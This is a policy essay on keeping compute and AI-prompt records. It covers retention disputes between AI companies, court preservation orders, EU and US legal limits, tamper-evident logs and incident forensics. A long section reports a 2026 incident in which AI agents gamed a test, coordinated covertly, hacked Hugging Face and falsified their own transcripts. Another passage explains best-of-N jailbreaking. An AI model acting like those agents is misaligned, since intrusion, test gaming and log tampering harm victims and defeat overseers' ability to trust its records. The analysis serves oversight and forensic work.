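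| Training code, data and checkpoints | The developer's methods, possible copyright infringement, the model itself | Rival developers, intelligence services, litigants |
| Users' prompts and outputs | Illness, legal trouble, political views, other companies' secrets | Litigants, police, blackmailers, competitors |

Prompts come last because they concern the most people, most of whom have no contract with the compute provider and have never heard of the scheme. A stolen checkpoint of a dangerous model could still do more damage than any leaked chat.

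Even a total can reveal how much one customer used. Suppose a site has two customers, and the provider publishes a total of 5 million accelerator-hours for June. The customer that used 3.2 million can work out that the other used 1.8 million, the equivalent of running 2,500 accelerators all month. Statistical offices avoid this by withholding any total that one or two companies dominate, and a provider can do the same.

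Telemetry is sensitive because software can infer a model's architecture from it, at least under laboratory conditions. A provider could give a regulator hourly power readings and keep the ten-second readings sealed. The regulator would still see that 10,000 chips ran at full load for a month, but a rival who obtained the hourly readings would learn much less about the training.

The danger also grows with the size of the archive. Global Security Mag quotes Donald McFarlane of the security company Xcape as saying that thousands of individually mundane interactions can together reveal extraordinarily sensitive information about a person or company.

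### Why Anthropic began keeping prompts

AI companies publicly disagreed in 2026 about how long to keep the most sensitive of these records. By default, OpenAI keeps the logs it uses to detect abuse, which may contain prompts and outputs, for up to 30 days, according to its developer documentation. Approved business customers can choose zero data retention instead. Anthropic offered the same choice for all its models until 9 June 2026, when it withdrew the option for its most capable ones, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets a 30-day retention period for prompts and outputs on every platform that offers these models. The change affected only organisations that had zero retention, since Anthropic already kept consumers' chats.

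Anthropic argues that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In "best-of-N jailbreaking", for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. If each variation had a 1% chance, 300 of them would have a 95% chance of at least one success. A filter that checks each request without keeping a record can't detect that the same account has already tried 299 times. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* gives another example. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access, or what security tools can detect, in a later one, and either conversation alone could come from an honest security engineer.

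The argument is sound for detection, and OpenAI accepts it too. It supports a short retention period better than a long one, because automated systems can compare requests within days. Keeping text for thirty days is much less useful for investigations. If a company discovers in September that an attacker used a model against it in June, Anthropic will have deleted the text unless its safety systems flagged it or the law required Anthropic to keep it.

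Anthropic also bars its staff from reading the text by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open conversations through a controlled process, for example when an automated system has flagged them. A "tamper-proof" log that the reviewers can't alter records each access. This protects customers against a curious reviewer, but it would protect them against Anthropic's management only if an outsider also received the log's hashes.

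Under the policy, when customers use the models through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Agent Platform, the retained text stays with Amazon or Google. A cloud company that normally avoids seeing its customers' content then stores 30 days of it.

### The customers' reply

Anthropic predicted in a report that the policy would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't follow (quoted in Metz, *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*). One consultant told Forlini that many companies had an "almost allergic reaction" (*While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, 2026).

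By September some large customers had restricted their use of the models. According to Global Security Mag, Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, pressed Anthropic for an irrevocable guarantee of zero data retention before offering the latest model through its products. Nvidia limited Anthropic's models to less sensitive work and used its own Nemotron models for proprietary projects. Booz Allen, a consultancy with many government clients, barred employees from using Anthropic's commercial model for cybersecurity work involving proprietary software. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* cites The Information's reporting for its account of such restrictions.

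Many executives fear that AI companies will learn from their data and then compete with them. Anthropic and OpenAI say they don't train on business customers' data without permission, and keeping a 30-day log doesn't change that promise. Forlini reports warnings from some of the most vocal critics, the heads of Microsoft and Palantir, who have a commercial interest because their companies offer businesses other ways to use AI.

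The practical objections are stronger. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports what more than 100 customers told the company. A bank that lets another company store its data has to notify its own clients, update contracts and audit the new supplier. Only people with the right clearance may see some material, such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports, so a reviewer at Anthropic can't look at it even to clear a false alarm.

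Other practitioners found the outcry excessive. John Strand, who owns the security company Black Hills Information Security, told Global Security Mag that companies already log their databases and email for security, and that anyone whose data is too sensitive to be logged can run an open model on their own machines. Forlini notes, however, that open models take more expertise to run and may lack the most advanced capabilities.

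### Looking for misuse without reading the text

OpenAI used the dispute to promote an alternative called Private Safety Processing, which it announced on 19 August in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Under zero retention, the text stays on infrastructure the customer controls. Automated systems examine related conversations there and send OpenAI only a short signal about the type of risk. Even when the systems flag the text, OpenAI's staff receive it only if the customer chooses to share it.

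Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in September, and temporarily restored zero retention for eligible customers. Metz reports that an early version was due on 23 November. Customers still have to keep prompts and answers for 30 days, but in their own cloud storage and under their own encryption keys. The cloud company runs Anthropic's software, which occasionally scans the stored text for about 15 minutes. If the software finds a problem, the customer gets the details and Anthropic gets only an alert.

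The two companies now offer these arrangements:

| Arrangement | Where the text is | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, default | OpenAI, up to 30 days in most cases | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, zero data retention | Nowhere at OpenAI after processing, with exceptions | The customer, if it keeps a copy |
| OpenAI, zero retention with Private Safety Processing | Storage that the customer controls | The customer |
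| OpenAI, Private Retention | OpenAI, encrypted | No human reviewer, unless the law requires it |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | OpenAI keeps conversations that its systems flag | OpenAI's reviewers |
| Anthropic, standard rule for its most capable models | Anthropic or a cloud partner, at least 30 days | Approved reviewers, for flagged text |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer's cloud account, 30 days | The customer |

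"Zero" retention has many exceptions. OpenAI keeps any image that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, because the law requires it to report such material. Features that process files or large batches of requests store data even for customers with zero retention. OpenAI also reserves the right to deny a particular customer zero retention on a given model, with written notice. Google's terms also vary by feature. According to Business Standard, Google can store the prompt and output for 30 days when a Gemini answer draws on Google Maps.

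Privacy here also depends on trusting the software that does the scanning. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* points out that users of these clouds still have to trust the hardware manufacturer and the abuse-monitoring system, among others, so the privacy guarantee is weaker than that of end-to-end encryption. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a conference talk from OpenAI, Tetali argues more optimistically that encryption and hardware attestation can improve safety and privacy together.

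Storage under the customer's control works well for an investigator when a thief has stolen an honest customer's password, because that customer wants to find the thief. But if the customer is the attacker, this storage has a serious weakness, because the customer receives the warning and holds both the key and the only copy of the evidence. The AI company could reduce this problem by keeping a hash of each conversation combined with a random number that only the customer stores. The hash would reveal nothing about the text, but it would let an investigator detect later edits. The customer could still delete the conversation, and would then have to explain why.

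Businesses also need some of this text to protect themselves. A guide on Mondaq warns that a company may have nothing to show a court if it never kept the AI output behind a disputed decision. The guide recommends that companies decide what to keep for each type of use, and test whether they can preserve relevant records without preserving every interaction.

### When a court wanted the deleted chats

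Lawsuits against OpenAI show why customers worry about stored text even if they trust the company that stores it. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other publishers brought similar cases. The publishers suspected that people were using ChatGPT to read articles without paying and then deleting the conversations.

On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, until further notice. OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days. The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts, and business customers who used the models through OpenAI's API, except those with zero retention. It didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise or ChatGPT Edu. OpenAI objected that the order broke its promises to users, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June.

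The duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement the court approved on 9 October. OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had already saved under the order, and to keep preserving data from certain accounts the publishers had identified.

The publishers and OpenAI also disagreed about which chats the publishers could read. In November 2025 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a random sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations after removing identifying details. OpenAI had wanted to search the sample and produce only the relevant chats. Judge Stein upheld the order in January 2026. The conversations dated from December 2022 to November 2024, so they weren't the deleted chats that OpenAI had kept under the earlier 2025 order. They came from people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit, and removing a name does little to protect someone who has described their job,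 town and illness.

The case shows that a court can suspend a company's deletion schedule for millions of people with a single order, so the schedule does not guarantee deletion. The order did not cover customers with zero retention, which gives other businesses a good reason to want the same arrangement. A record scheme that forces a developer to keep more text therefore also increases what future litigants can demand.

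### European limits on keeping records about everyone

The EU's Court of Justice has spent more than a decade on a similar problem with telephone and internet records. A 2006 directive made telecoms companies keep data on who contacted whom, when and from where, for between six months and two years. The court struck it down in *Digital Rights Ireland* in April 2014 because it covered practically everyone in Europe, including people with no link to crime, and lacked adequate limits on access. The directive also didn't require a court or independent body to approve requests beforehand.

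In *Tele2 Sverige* (December 2016) the court applied the same reasoning to national laws. Member states couldn't require general and indiscriminate retention of traffic and location data to fight crime, though they could require targeted retention for serious crime. The court has since allowed some exceptions:

- In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) it allowed general retention for a limited time when a state faces a serious and genuine threat to national security. It also allowed general retention of basic identity data, and orders to freeze existing data quickly after a crime.
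- In *SpaceNet* (2022) it rejected a German law with much shorter periods, of four weeks for location data and ten weeks for most other traffic data.
- In a 2024 case about online copyright infringement, it allowed general retention of internet addresses for ordinary crime, provided that companies store them strictly apart from other data so that nobody can build a picture of a person's life.

These rulings apply only partly to records of accelerator-hours. The court was worried that call records reveal people's habits, movements and friendships, and that people who feel watched will speak less freely. A record that a company used 10,000 chips in June reveals none of this. The cases also interpreted a law on electronic communications services, and renting out accelerators isn't normally such a service. The court held in 2010 that companies can rely on data-protection rights only if the company's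 name identifies a person. Companies can still invoke their freedom to do business and the protection of trade secrets, so a duty to keep compute records has to be proportionate. Limiting the duty to customers that use more than, say, 1,000 accelerators would help, because it would then cover only a few large companies.

The comparison is much closer for request logs. Recording the time and account of every chat reveals when a person is awake, how often they seek help and perhaps which specialised service they use. If a government required every developer to keep these logs for a year so that the police could search them, the requirement would closely resemble the laws that the court rejected. The one-year period in the recommended schedule is therefore safer as a developer's own security practice than as a general legal duty.

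The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also applies to voluntary records about an identifiable person. Article 5 allows an organisation to keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires. Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased. Exceptions include records required by EU or national law and data needed for legal claims. A provider that joins a voluntary scheme can't claim that the law requires the records, so it needs another legal basis, probably its "legitimate interests", and has to justify each retention period.

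Records of a company's accelerator-hours raise few problems under these rules, but the file on the customer's owner raises more. A provider can easily defend keeping a company's registration number for ten years. A scan of a director's passport is harder to justify. The provider could delete the scan five years after the contract ends, as EU anti-money-laundering rules generally require of banks, and keep only the result of the identity check.

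### American constitutional limits

*Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a student note in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, examines the separate questions raised by the US Constitution. Lu concludes that the Constitution allows the government to require providers to report objective figures, such as how much processing power a customer used or how long training lasted. This conclusion does not extend to requiring providers to decrypt customers' data.

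The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable government searches. It doesn't bind a company that searches its own systems for its own reasons, but it may bind one that searches on the government's behalf. Lu draws on cases about child abuse images, which US law requires online services to report but not to look for. Several appeals courts have held that services that search voluntarily aren't acting for the government. The 2024 Commerce Department proposal followed the same pattern, since it covered training runs that the provider already knew about. If a law instead made providers inspect training data, which they don't normally do, courts could treat the inspection as a government search.

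If a provider's software flags a job as suspicious, officials might open the customer's files before anyone at the company has checked the job. Appeals courts disagree about whether officials need a warrant in comparable cases. Lu cites two courts that found the government's search went beyond the company's and two that found it didn't. Until the Supreme Court settles this, officials should treat a telemetry alarm as a reason to ask for a warrant.

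Lu also argues that customers who encrypt their data can reasonably expect privacy, even on someone else's computers. Courts haven't decided that question for cloud data, and the legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued that encryption can't create such an expectation. Lu's First Amendment argument is that code is expression, so a law that forces a provider to write decryption tools compels it to speak. Mandatory reports could raise the same objection if they require a subjective judgement, such as whether a model might help hackers.

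A law is therefore safer if it requires the number of accelerators, the chip model and the dates of use. The provider's own bills, encrypted with a key that outside holders share, don't raise Lu's objection, because nobody has to break a customer's encryption to read them. A law that required escrow of a customer's checkpoints would be more open to challenge.

A duty to keep records about named customers has a better chance of surviving a court challenge than a duty to send them all to the government. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court considered a city rule that let police inspect hotels' guest registers on demand. The court left in place the duty to keep the registers, but held that a hotel must first have a chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. In 2019 a federal judge in New York provisionally blocked a city law that would have made Airbnb hand over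 data about its hosts every month, because the bulk demand probably violated the Fourth Amendment.

### Erasing data from a log that can't change

Deleting or altering any entry in a Merkle-tree log breaks its proofs, which seems incompatible with the right to erasure. The solution is to keep personal data out of the log from the start and store only a suitable hash there.

A plain hash doesn't hide a value that someone can guess. For example, a competitor that rents from the same provider knows the format of customer 4471's June line from its own invoices. If there are 10,000 possible customer numbers and 20,000 possible quantities of accelerators, only 200 million different lines could describe a full month's rental in June. A fast graphics card can compute about ten billion hashes a second, so it could try every line in about 0.02 seconds and find the one that matches. IPv4 internet addresses,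 the older and still common type, have about 4.3 billion possible values, so the same card could try them all in less than half a second.

| What goes into the log | Can an outsider guess the value? | Can the provider erase one record? | Secret to store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain hash | Yes, if there are few possible values | No | None |
| Hash with a random number that the log also shows | Yes, one entry at a time | No | None |
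| Hash with a secret random number (a salt) for each record | No | Yes | 32 bytes per record |
| Keyed hash, with one key per customer and month | No | Only the whole month | 32 bytes per customer and month |

A keyed hash also gives the same result whenever the same value appears under the same key, so a reader can see, for example, that an unknown person came back 40 times. Using a separate secret number for each record prevents this. For a billion requests a day, the numbers take up 32 GB a day, and storing 30 days of them costs about $22 a month at the earlier list price.

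With a secret number for each record, erasure works like this for the file on a customer's owner:

1. The provider encrypts the owner's name and documents with a separate key and stores them outside the log.
2. It joins the record to a random 32-byte number, hashes the two together and enters only the hash in the log.
3. When the retention period ends, or the owner makes a valid request, someone checks that no legal hold applies.
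4. The provider deletes the file and the random number, and the outside holders destroy the key.
5. The provider logs the deletion, with the number of the old entry and the rule that allowed it.

The old hash stays in the tree, so every earlier proof still works. An auditor can see that an entry existed and why the provider erased the data, but can no longer find out whose name the entry contained.

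A dishonest manager could also destroy the key to get rid of evidence, so the provider shouldn't be able to do it alone. When asked to destroy the key, all the outside holders should destroy their shares, but each can first check the request against the retention schedule. Destroying the key matters most for write-once storage, where the encrypted file may survive until the lock expires. Someone could eventually break the encryption, so personal data should never be locked for longer than its retention period.

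The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, addressed the same conflict in its guidelines on blockchains, published for consultation in April 2025. Blockchains are as difficult to edit as a provider's log. The board advises against putting readable personal data on a chain and recommends storing it elsewhere, keeping only a keyed or salted hash or a similar commitment on the chain. It doesn't accept technical impossibility as an excuse for ignoring people's rights, and warns that operators who failed to plan for erasure might have to delete a whole chain.

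The Board generally regards hashed data as personal as long as someone can link it to a person. The Court of Justice qualified this in September 2025, holding in *EDPS v SRB* that coded data might not be personal for a recipient who has no realistic means of identifying anyone. That should help a witness that receives only root hashes, but it helps the provider less, because the provider has the original records until it deletes them.

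The archive's own audit log records which employee read or deleted each file, so it also needs to limit what it reveals. It can identify employees by code, with the list matching codes to names kept in a separate file.

### Who may open the records

Whoever wants to read a record should need stronger grounds the more it reveals.

| Record | What the reader needs | When the customer learns of it |
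|---|---|---|
| Site totals | Nothing beyond a regular report | Not applicable |
| Identity and hours of one customer | A written legal demand that the provider can contest before a court | Beforehand, unless a judge allows a delay |
| Detailed telemetry | The same, plus a specific discrepancy to investigate | Beforehand, unless a judge allows a delay |
| Training data and checkpoints | A random draw under the scheme, or a court order; examination in a sealed environment | The developer takes part |
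| Prompts and outputs | A warrant that names the accounts and dates | As soon as notice no longer endangers the investigation |

Suppose a regulator wants to know who could have trained an undeclared model in June. It can ask for every job that month that used more than 1,000 accelerators, and the provider can answer with code numbers in place of names. If 12 of the provider's 3,000 customers ran jobs that large, the answer leaves out the other 2,988. The regulator then compares the 12 with the declared training runs. If 11 match, it asks only for the name of the twelfth customer.

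Two people who don't report to each other should approve each disclosure, for example one at the provider and one at the escrow agent. The same rule should apply when the provider's employees look up records, since they could otherwise see a competitor's orders without legal process. Emergencies need an exception. If an attack is under way, the two approvers could release the records at once, as long as a judge reviews the decision within a couple of days and the investigators delete their copies if the judge finds the release unjustified.

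The rule requiring notice to customers is the most likely to fail, because US courts can forbid a provider from telling a customer about a demand for records. A contract should therefore promise notice as soon as the law allows. *Tele2* similarly requires European authorities to notify the people affected once doing so no longer endangers the investigation.

The audit log should record every search, including those that find nothing, because an official who looks up a journalist or a former partner may learn what they want without exporting a file. The text of a search can reveal a secret investigation, so the log can at first hold only a hash of the search text, the stated reason and a random number, while the escrow agent keeps the readable version. When the disclosure delay expires, the agent gives the customer all three, and the customer can recompute the hash to check that nobody has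 changed them.

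## Testing the archive and using it in an investigation

A provider can follow the whole record schedule and still find during an investigation that nobody can open the offsite copy. Regular tests find such faults in time to repair them. After an incident, the provider has to stop its deletion routines within hours and be able to show that nobody changed the evidence on its way to the investigator. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, outside investigators could reconstruct most of what the AI agents had done, but the first transcripts they received covered only about 30% of the relevant activity.

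### Routine tests

The intervals and limits below are judgements, and a small provider could halve the frequency.

| Test | How often | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch a random encrypted file from the offsite copy and recompute its hash | Weekly | No file within 48 hours, or a different hash |
| Compare the provider's latest root with a witness's copy | Daily, by software | Different roots for the same number of entries, or no valid consistency proof |
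| Decrypt a random file with three key holders | Quarterly | The holders need more than five working days, or the file is unreadable |
| Try to delete a locked record and to shorten its retention period | Monthly, and after any change to the storage settings | Either command works, or nobody outside the operations team gets an alarm |
| Reconstruct one past run from the records alone | Yearly | The outsider has to ask the team for help, or can't explain more than 1% of the accelerator-hours |

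Someone other than the provider should choose the file for the weekly test. The tester must also check the file's hash against a root obtained from a witness, not the provider. The log should hold a hash of each encrypted file as well as a hash of its unencrypted contents, so that the weekly test can be done without the key holders. If a twentieth of the archived files were damaged, testing one random file a week would have a 93% chance of revealing the damage within a year.

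To check that the archive blocks deletion, testers should try to delete a dummy record, since a successful attempt on a real one would destroy evidence. The dummy has to enter the archive the same way as ordinary records, without the administrators knowing which one it is. Otherwise they could lock the test records properly and leave the rest unprotected. The tester must try to delete the original version permanently, not just hide it.

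The reconstruction test takes the most work. An engineer from another company gets only the archive and has to work out who rented the chips, when the run started and stopped, how much computing it used and which model it produced. For the example run of 10,000 accelerators, the answer should include 21.6 million accelerator-hours, about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations and 200 restarts. The test often fails for mundane reasons, such as a column that only one former employee could explain.

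The provider should log every failure, report it to the verifier, and then repair the bad copy from a good one. If the same test fails twice in a quarter, the verifier should check a few hundred records at once.

### When an incident or request arrives

1. **Place a legal hold.** The company's lawyers list the accounts, machines and dates that may matter. A narrow list avoids a hold as broad as the one in the New York Times case.
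2. **Freeze automatic deletion, starting with whatever will disappear first.** Under the recommended schedule, most checkpoints last one day, request text lasts 30 days at most and telemetry lasts five years. If the hold takes two days to reach the storage team, yesterday's checkpoints are already gone.
3. **Copy before repairing.** Engineers want to wipe and rebuild a compromised server as quickly as possible, but its disk may hold the only trace of what happened. They can disconnect the server, copy the disk and then rebuild.
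4. **Export with hashes.** The export should include the exact search that produced it, the number of records found, a hash of every file and the inclusion proofs. The search matters because a true but selective export can mislead.
5. **Start a custody log.** At every handover, the sender and the recipient both recompute the hashes and sign an entry with the time. If a file later differs, the log shows between which two signatures it changed.
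6. **Limit disclosure.** Investigators may need everything, but the public doesn't. If the company redacts a report, an outsider should hold a hash of the full version, so that a judge can later check what the company removed.
7. **End the hold in writing.** Normal deletion then resumes. Without a date for review, a hold can quietly turn a 30-day archive into a permanent one.

The hold may have to last weeks or months, which is how long METR thinks a full investigation could take, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators would also examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour, so the hold should cover the model's training records as well as the logs from the day of the incident.

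### The records of the July 2026 attack

Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions from logs of its own servers. OpenAI had the agents' messages to one another and their transcripts, which include the reasoning they wrote down as they worked. Server logs can show which files an intruder opened, but they are weak evidence of motive. Fortune (2026), drawing on Hugging Face's July account, reported that the agents were looking for answers to a test, whereas METR, which had access to the transcripts, concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test's scoring software worked.

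The companies first connected their records on 20 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, its staff found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files that the agents had stored with a third company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Its own investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same third-party account. The match is strong evidence because each company had collected its records separately.

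| Evidence | Who held it | What it showed | What was missing or uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1.2 million message-board entries, making up over 70,000 messages and files | OpenAI | How about 1,200 agents divided up the work | Messages sent through other channels |
| About 1,300 transcripts | OpenAI | Each agent's commands and reasoning | Exact times, some endings, activity lost when an agent's environment reset |
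| Server logs | Hugging Face | What the intruders did on its systems | The agents' reasoning |
| Security alerts and preserved storage | OpenAI | Earlier activity, back to 20 April | METR's review didn't cover it |

METR's investigators began with about 80 transcripts and soon had about 285, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. They checked how complete this set was by drawing 100 random messages from the board and looking for the agents that wrote them. They could trace only three of the 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the activity.

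In mid-August OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some already in the first set, this time selected by a simple search for the message board's address. METR sampled another 100 messages and found the exact action behind 93, a likely author for six more, and nothing for the last one. With one miss in 100, up to 4.7% of all messages could still have no author in the set (at 95% confidence), so the test only just supports coverage above 95%. It also can't detect an agent that never wrote to the board.

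METR learned only from the larger set that agents had falsified entries in their own transcripts. Providers can copy the method by drawing 100 lines from their bills and looking for the matching job records, then drawing 100 job records and looking for the matching lines in the bills.

The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so METR estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock, and checked the method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Resets had erased an estimated 3–4% of the agents' activity after they found the board. Many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. METR doesn't know why, and OpenAI's timeline has no entry for it. With a log of who or what ended each run, METR could have found out.

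The accounts of an earlier message board don't fully agree. OpenAI told METR that replacing a server on 6 July had erased the board, but OpenAI's own report says that it preserved the old server's storage the day before. Some evidence clearly survived, because the report gives the time of the first message as 17:06 UTC on 12 May. If those logs had been kept for only 30 days, OpenAI would have had none from before 20 June by the time it made the connection to Hugging Face.

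OpenAI copied the later board on 20 July, a day after agents gained administrator access to the systems that hosted it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents changed the messages in any important way, but can't rule it out. If a witness had held regular root hashes of the board, investigators could have tested directly whether the messages had been changed.

METR and OpenAI also give different accounts of tampering. METR found false entries in at least 96 transcripts, all apparently small experiments. OpenAI reports that no tampering attempt it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. Both statements could be true if those logs differ from the transcripts METR read, but OpenAI's report doesn't explain the difference.

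OpenAI's report doesn't say whether the company placed a legal hold, whether anyone outside the company held hashes of the logs, or whether staff copied the disks of compromised machines before wiping them. It also doesn't mention accelerator-hours or any other records from a compute provider. METR had to rely on OpenAI's word that the transcripts were unredacted, though it noticed no sign of redaction.

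Good records also didn't guarantee a quick response. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced it to agents using a server as a message board. The people on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. An archive should therefore keep each alert with the name of the person who dealt with it and the reason for the decision.

Nobody could read all the transcripts in six days, so METR used AI agents for most of the analysis, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. One agent overlooked a large part of the data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that the agents had misled it. For the next investigation, it would be sensible to use models from at least two developers and compare the results.

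OpenAI also set the terms of the review. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked for a review of 7–13 July only. The formal review period began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts came from those seven days. OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't public, and it allowed METR to print only 30 quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR said it knew of no important redactions beyond those it had marked. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* still called the terms extremely restrictive, and wanted investigators to have the same access as US transport-accident investigators, by law if necessary. That level of access seems right for serious incidents, since the next company may be less forthcoming.

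### What a gap or mismatch proves

MIRI distinguishes three ways in which a check can go wrong, and they justify different conclusions.

| Result | What it establishes | Possible innocent cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider can't produce a record that fits the hash | It has lost or changed something that it once committed to | Disk fault, lost key | Restore the offsite copy |
| Repeating the computation gives a different result | The record, the declared settings or the test is wrong | Faulty chip, wrong software version | Repeat on other hardware |
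| The checking computers disagree with one another | At least one of them is faulty or compromised | Software bug | Release nothing, and examine the checkers |

MIRI treats only the first as an outright failure by the provider, and even that doesn't prove a violation. If the offsite copy matches the hash and the provider's copy doesn't, the provider's copy was changed after the commitment, but the hashes can't show who or what changed it, or why.

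The form of the damage often helps distinguish tampering from accident. A failing disk scrambles data regardless of its meaning, so it is unlikely to change 2,048 accelerators to 204 in an otherwise intact billing line, or to lose one customer's records for a single week in June. However, a careful cheat would destroy a whole disk to make the loss look accidental.

MIRI warns that the checks deter nobody if the provider can dismiss every mismatch as a malfunction, and that an agreement between states would soon collapse if the verifier treated every bug as cheating. It wants both sides to agree on a series of steps, each disclosing more than the last, until they can tell whether a mismatch came from a fault or from malice. It does not specify the steps, because they are partly a political question.

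Both sides also need a limit on faults, since a verifier could send a signal by making its machine fail. According to MIRI, each failure can leak one bit. At two faults a month, leaking a 256-bit key would take more than ten years.

A missing record is more suspicious when honest providers rarely lose one. Suppose 100 of 10,000 audited providers have broken the rules. If half of those 100 destroy the incriminating record, and honest providers accidentally lose the same record 0.5% of the time, about 50 rule-breaking and 50 honest providers will be unable to produce it. Without other evidence, a provider missing the record is then about as likely to be honest as to have broken the rules.

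Now suppose that every record also has an outside copy, with the same 0.5% risk of accidental loss, and that only 5% of guilty providers destroy both. About five guilty providers will have no copy left, compared with an average of 0.25 honest ones, so 95% of the providers with missing records will be guilty. These rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that one accident doesn't destroy both copies. But an outside copy both restores lost records and makes the remaining losses much harder to excuse.

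### Penalties in the United States

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets courts sanction a party for losing electronic records it should have preserved for current or expected litigation. The rule applies only if the records were lost because the party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve them, and they can't be restored or replaced. A company that can produce a good offsite copy therefore avoids these sanctions.

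If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures no greater than necessary to repair the harm, such as allowing extra evidence about the loss. The judge can impose the most severe sanctions only after finding that the party that lost the records intended to deprive its opponent of the information. The judge may then presume that the lost records were unfavourable to that party, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, or decide the whole case against that party.

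The rule covers only parties to the lawsuit. If the developer is a party and the compute provider isn't, the other side should subpoena the provider before its telemetry expires.

Destroying records can also be a crime. Under 18 U.S.C. 1519, anyone who knowingly destroys, alters or falsifies a record, intending to obstruct a federal investigation, faces up to 20 years in prison, even if the investigation hasn't started yet. The statute also covers false entries, so inventing accelerator-hours can be as serious as deleting records of them. But it doesn't cover careless destruction, and it is hard to apply to an AI agent that deletes logs on its own. Robinson reports that, under the Justice Department's December memorandum, a system's unexpected behaviour doesn't by itself create criminal liability.

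Epic Games's antitrust case against Google shows how courts treat automatic deletion. Messages in Google's internal chats disappeared after 24 hours if employees left the history off. Google let employees decide which chats to keep, even when lawsuits obliged it to preserve evidence. In March 2023 Judge James Donato found that Google had failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the chats and had intended to keep them out of the litigation. At the trial that December, he told the jurors that they could infer that the lost messages would have been unfavourable to Google, and they found for Epic.

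Two other judges criticised the same practice but imposed no sanction. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled against Google over its search business and decided that sanctions wouldn't change the result. He warned that companies that leave preservation to their employees do so at their own risk. Judge Leonie Brinkema took a similar position in April 2025, in the case about Google's advertising technology. A provider's legal hold should therefore change the storage settings directly, because a memo asking staff to save things is not enough.

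### Presuming the worst from a missing record

The most severe form of each of these penalties depends on intent, which is hard to prove when the best evidence of it is gone. A law could instead presume that a missing record would have shown a violation, unless the provider proves otherwise. The provider controls the archive, knows what was in it and can keep a second copy cheaply. The presumption would also leave the provider little to gain from destroying an incriminating record.

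There are also serious arguments against such a presumption. The committee that wrote the current version of Rule 37(e) in 2015 rejected earlier decisions that had allowed it for negligence, because carelessly lost information could have favoured the side that lost it. A presumption would hurt small providers with weak systems most. It could reward a rival or an intruder for wiping a company's logs, and it would encourage companies to keep personal data for longer than they should. In a voluntary scheme, it would also give companies a reason to promise to keep fewer records.

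On balance, a limited presumption against the provider seems justified for bills, accelerator-hours and telemetry, which are cheap to duplicate and reveal little about individuals. It should apply only if a law requires both the record and an outside copy, and both are missing. It should never apply to prompts and outputs. The provider could rebut it with power readings, customers' invoices or evidence that an outsider had attacked both archives.

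The presumption should also be proportional to the gap. If nobody can say what 10,000 accelerators did for a day, a regulator could assume that they trained a model at 40% utilisation, performing about 3.5 × 10²³ operations. That is about 3% of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, so a one-day fault would rarely have serious consequences. A 30-day gap would cross the threshold, and the provider would face the same duties as if it had declared a run of that size. Prosecutors could not rely on the presumption in US criminal trials, because the Constitution requires them to prove every element of an offence.
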